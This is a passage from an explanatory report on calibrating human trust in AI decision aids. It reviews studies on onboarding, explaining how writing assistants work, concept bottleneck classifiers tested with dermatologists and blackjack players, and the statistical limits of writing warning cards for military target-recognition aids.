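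Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. This is weak evidence against learning, because they could not fit reliable models of calibration over time. Participants also never found out which predictions were right, and a layperson can't tell from a photograph. Workers in the Marvin game, by contrast, saw the result of every choice.

The researchers divided the cases into five sets. The set a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in the calibration of trust, compared with 3% for the onboarding. They conclude that participants noticed how good the predictions were. Some of this effect may come from how calibration is calculated. A person who noticed nothing and gave a trust rating of 70 would be perfectly calibrated for a set with 70% accuracy but 20 points off for a set with 90%. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings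 themselves.

### Teaching how the system works

Onboarding can also explain how a system produces its output. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested this with 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools. Each wrote a cover letter with an assistant that suggested phrases, and the researchers put a spelling or grammar error into two of every five suggestions. Half watched a four-minute video about using the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute video that also explained how a language model generates the suggestions and how the system filters them.

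The longer video improved viewers' understanding of the system, and they found the assistant easier to use. But their letters contained more errors, by 0.67 standard deviations. The letters were otherwise about equally good. An exploratory analysis showed that these viewers also accepted more faulty suggestions per word.

Rismani and colleagues suspect that understanding the system made people trust it too much. The finding needs to be replicated, because a pilot with eight people had the opposite result. In the pilot, 11% of the suggestions people accepted after the longer video were faulty, compared with 22% after the shorter one. A smaller share of the longer-video group were native English speakers (42% against 67%), although the researchers found no significant effect of native language.

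The result makes sense because the researchers chose at random which suggestions to spoil, so knowledge of language models could not have helped anyone predict the errors. The participants learned how the assistant works but not when it errs, and they could catch mistakes only by reading each suggestion closely.

### Classifiers built on named concepts

Instead of describing a finished network's errors, developers can build a network that partly works with terms its users know. A concept bottleneck model first estimates named concepts and then calculates the label from those estimates alone:

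ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the image, ĉ is a list of estimates between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), and ŷ is the label. For the truck with the long pipe, such an aid might report "launch tube: 0.9" and label the truck "launcher". An operator who recognizes the pipe can set the estimate to 0, which may change the label to "truck".

This approach falls between a written rule and an ordinary network. The operator can read what goes into the label, but g is still a neural network and can learn shortcuts. If every launch tube in the training photographs was on sand, g may report a tube whenever it detects sand. The operator can check for that error by looking for the tube, which is easier than interpreting a highlighted patch of sand on a saliency map.

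Furby, Cunnington and colleagues tested these models with people in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025). Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged whether ten photographs showed melanoma or a harmless growth. The model was right on seven of the ten. It displayed estimates for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and participants could change the estimates.

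Seven of the 12 participants changed the model's concept estimates. They made 93 changes, but only 14 altered the model's label. These seven diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, compared with 78.0% for the participants who changed nothing. With 12 people, the study could have detected only a very large difference. The changes usually made the concept estimates more accurate, but the model's labels generally did not improve. The model probably weights the concepts differently than doctors do, so a doctor can correct a concept and still get a worse label.

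When doctors changed concepts for a photograph, they agreed with the model's original label 66% of the time, close to its accuracy of 70%. When they made no changes, they agreed 82% of the time. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that making changes helps people calibrate their trust. But doctors may change concepts mainly when they already doubt the label, which would produce the same figures.

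In a second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model's advice. With an accurate model, players chose the best move 91.0% of the time when they saw its concepts, such as the total of their cards, and 84.6% when they saw only its advice. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. Letting players change the concepts did not significantly improve their choices further. Blackjack suits this method unusually well because a few concepts determine the best move. Concept models have more to offer for images than for radar tracks, which already consist of named measurements.

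### Tested conditions compared with written rules

The warning "The aid is often wrong about vehicles on sand" fits on a card as easily as the five-condition missile rule, but engineers have to estimate it from a sample rather than deduce it. If the aid is right on 22 of 40 test photographs, its true accuracy on sand could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%, which is below the usual threshold of 80%. If it is right on 30 of 40, the range is about 62% to 88%. That range includes the threshold, so the test would not show whether operators should accept the labels.

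When engineers search for groups of photographs on which an aid does poorly, some groups will look weak only by chance. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time on every kind of photograph, and engineers examine 100 groups of 20 photographs each. By chance, the aid will make five or more errors in about four of the groups, an apparent accuracy of 75% or less. Operators who learned to distrust the aid on those groups would be doing so without good reason. Engineers can guard against this by testing the aid on new photographs of the same kind before they put a group on the card.

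A card made from tests also has gaps that the operator can't see. If none of the test photographs showed snow, the card won't cover snow, and an operator may assume the classifier works well there. In the 2021 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, the lessons left out two of the 11 topics. Workers handed the AI 47% of the questions on those two topics and 56% of the questions on the others, so they were at most slightly more cautious on the topics they hadn't been taught about.

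Retraining the network can move its errors elsewhere, as in the earlier example of a software update. A warning can also go out of date while the network stays the same. In the earlier region with 160 vehicles, 30 of the 54 "launcher" labels on sand were right, or 56%. If the enemy parks another 270 launchers on sand, 93% of such labels will be right, and an operator who still rejects them because of the card will mostly be rejecting real launchers. Each warning therefore needs to state the software version, the place and date of the tests, and the number of cases tested, so that a crew can tell when it no longer applies.
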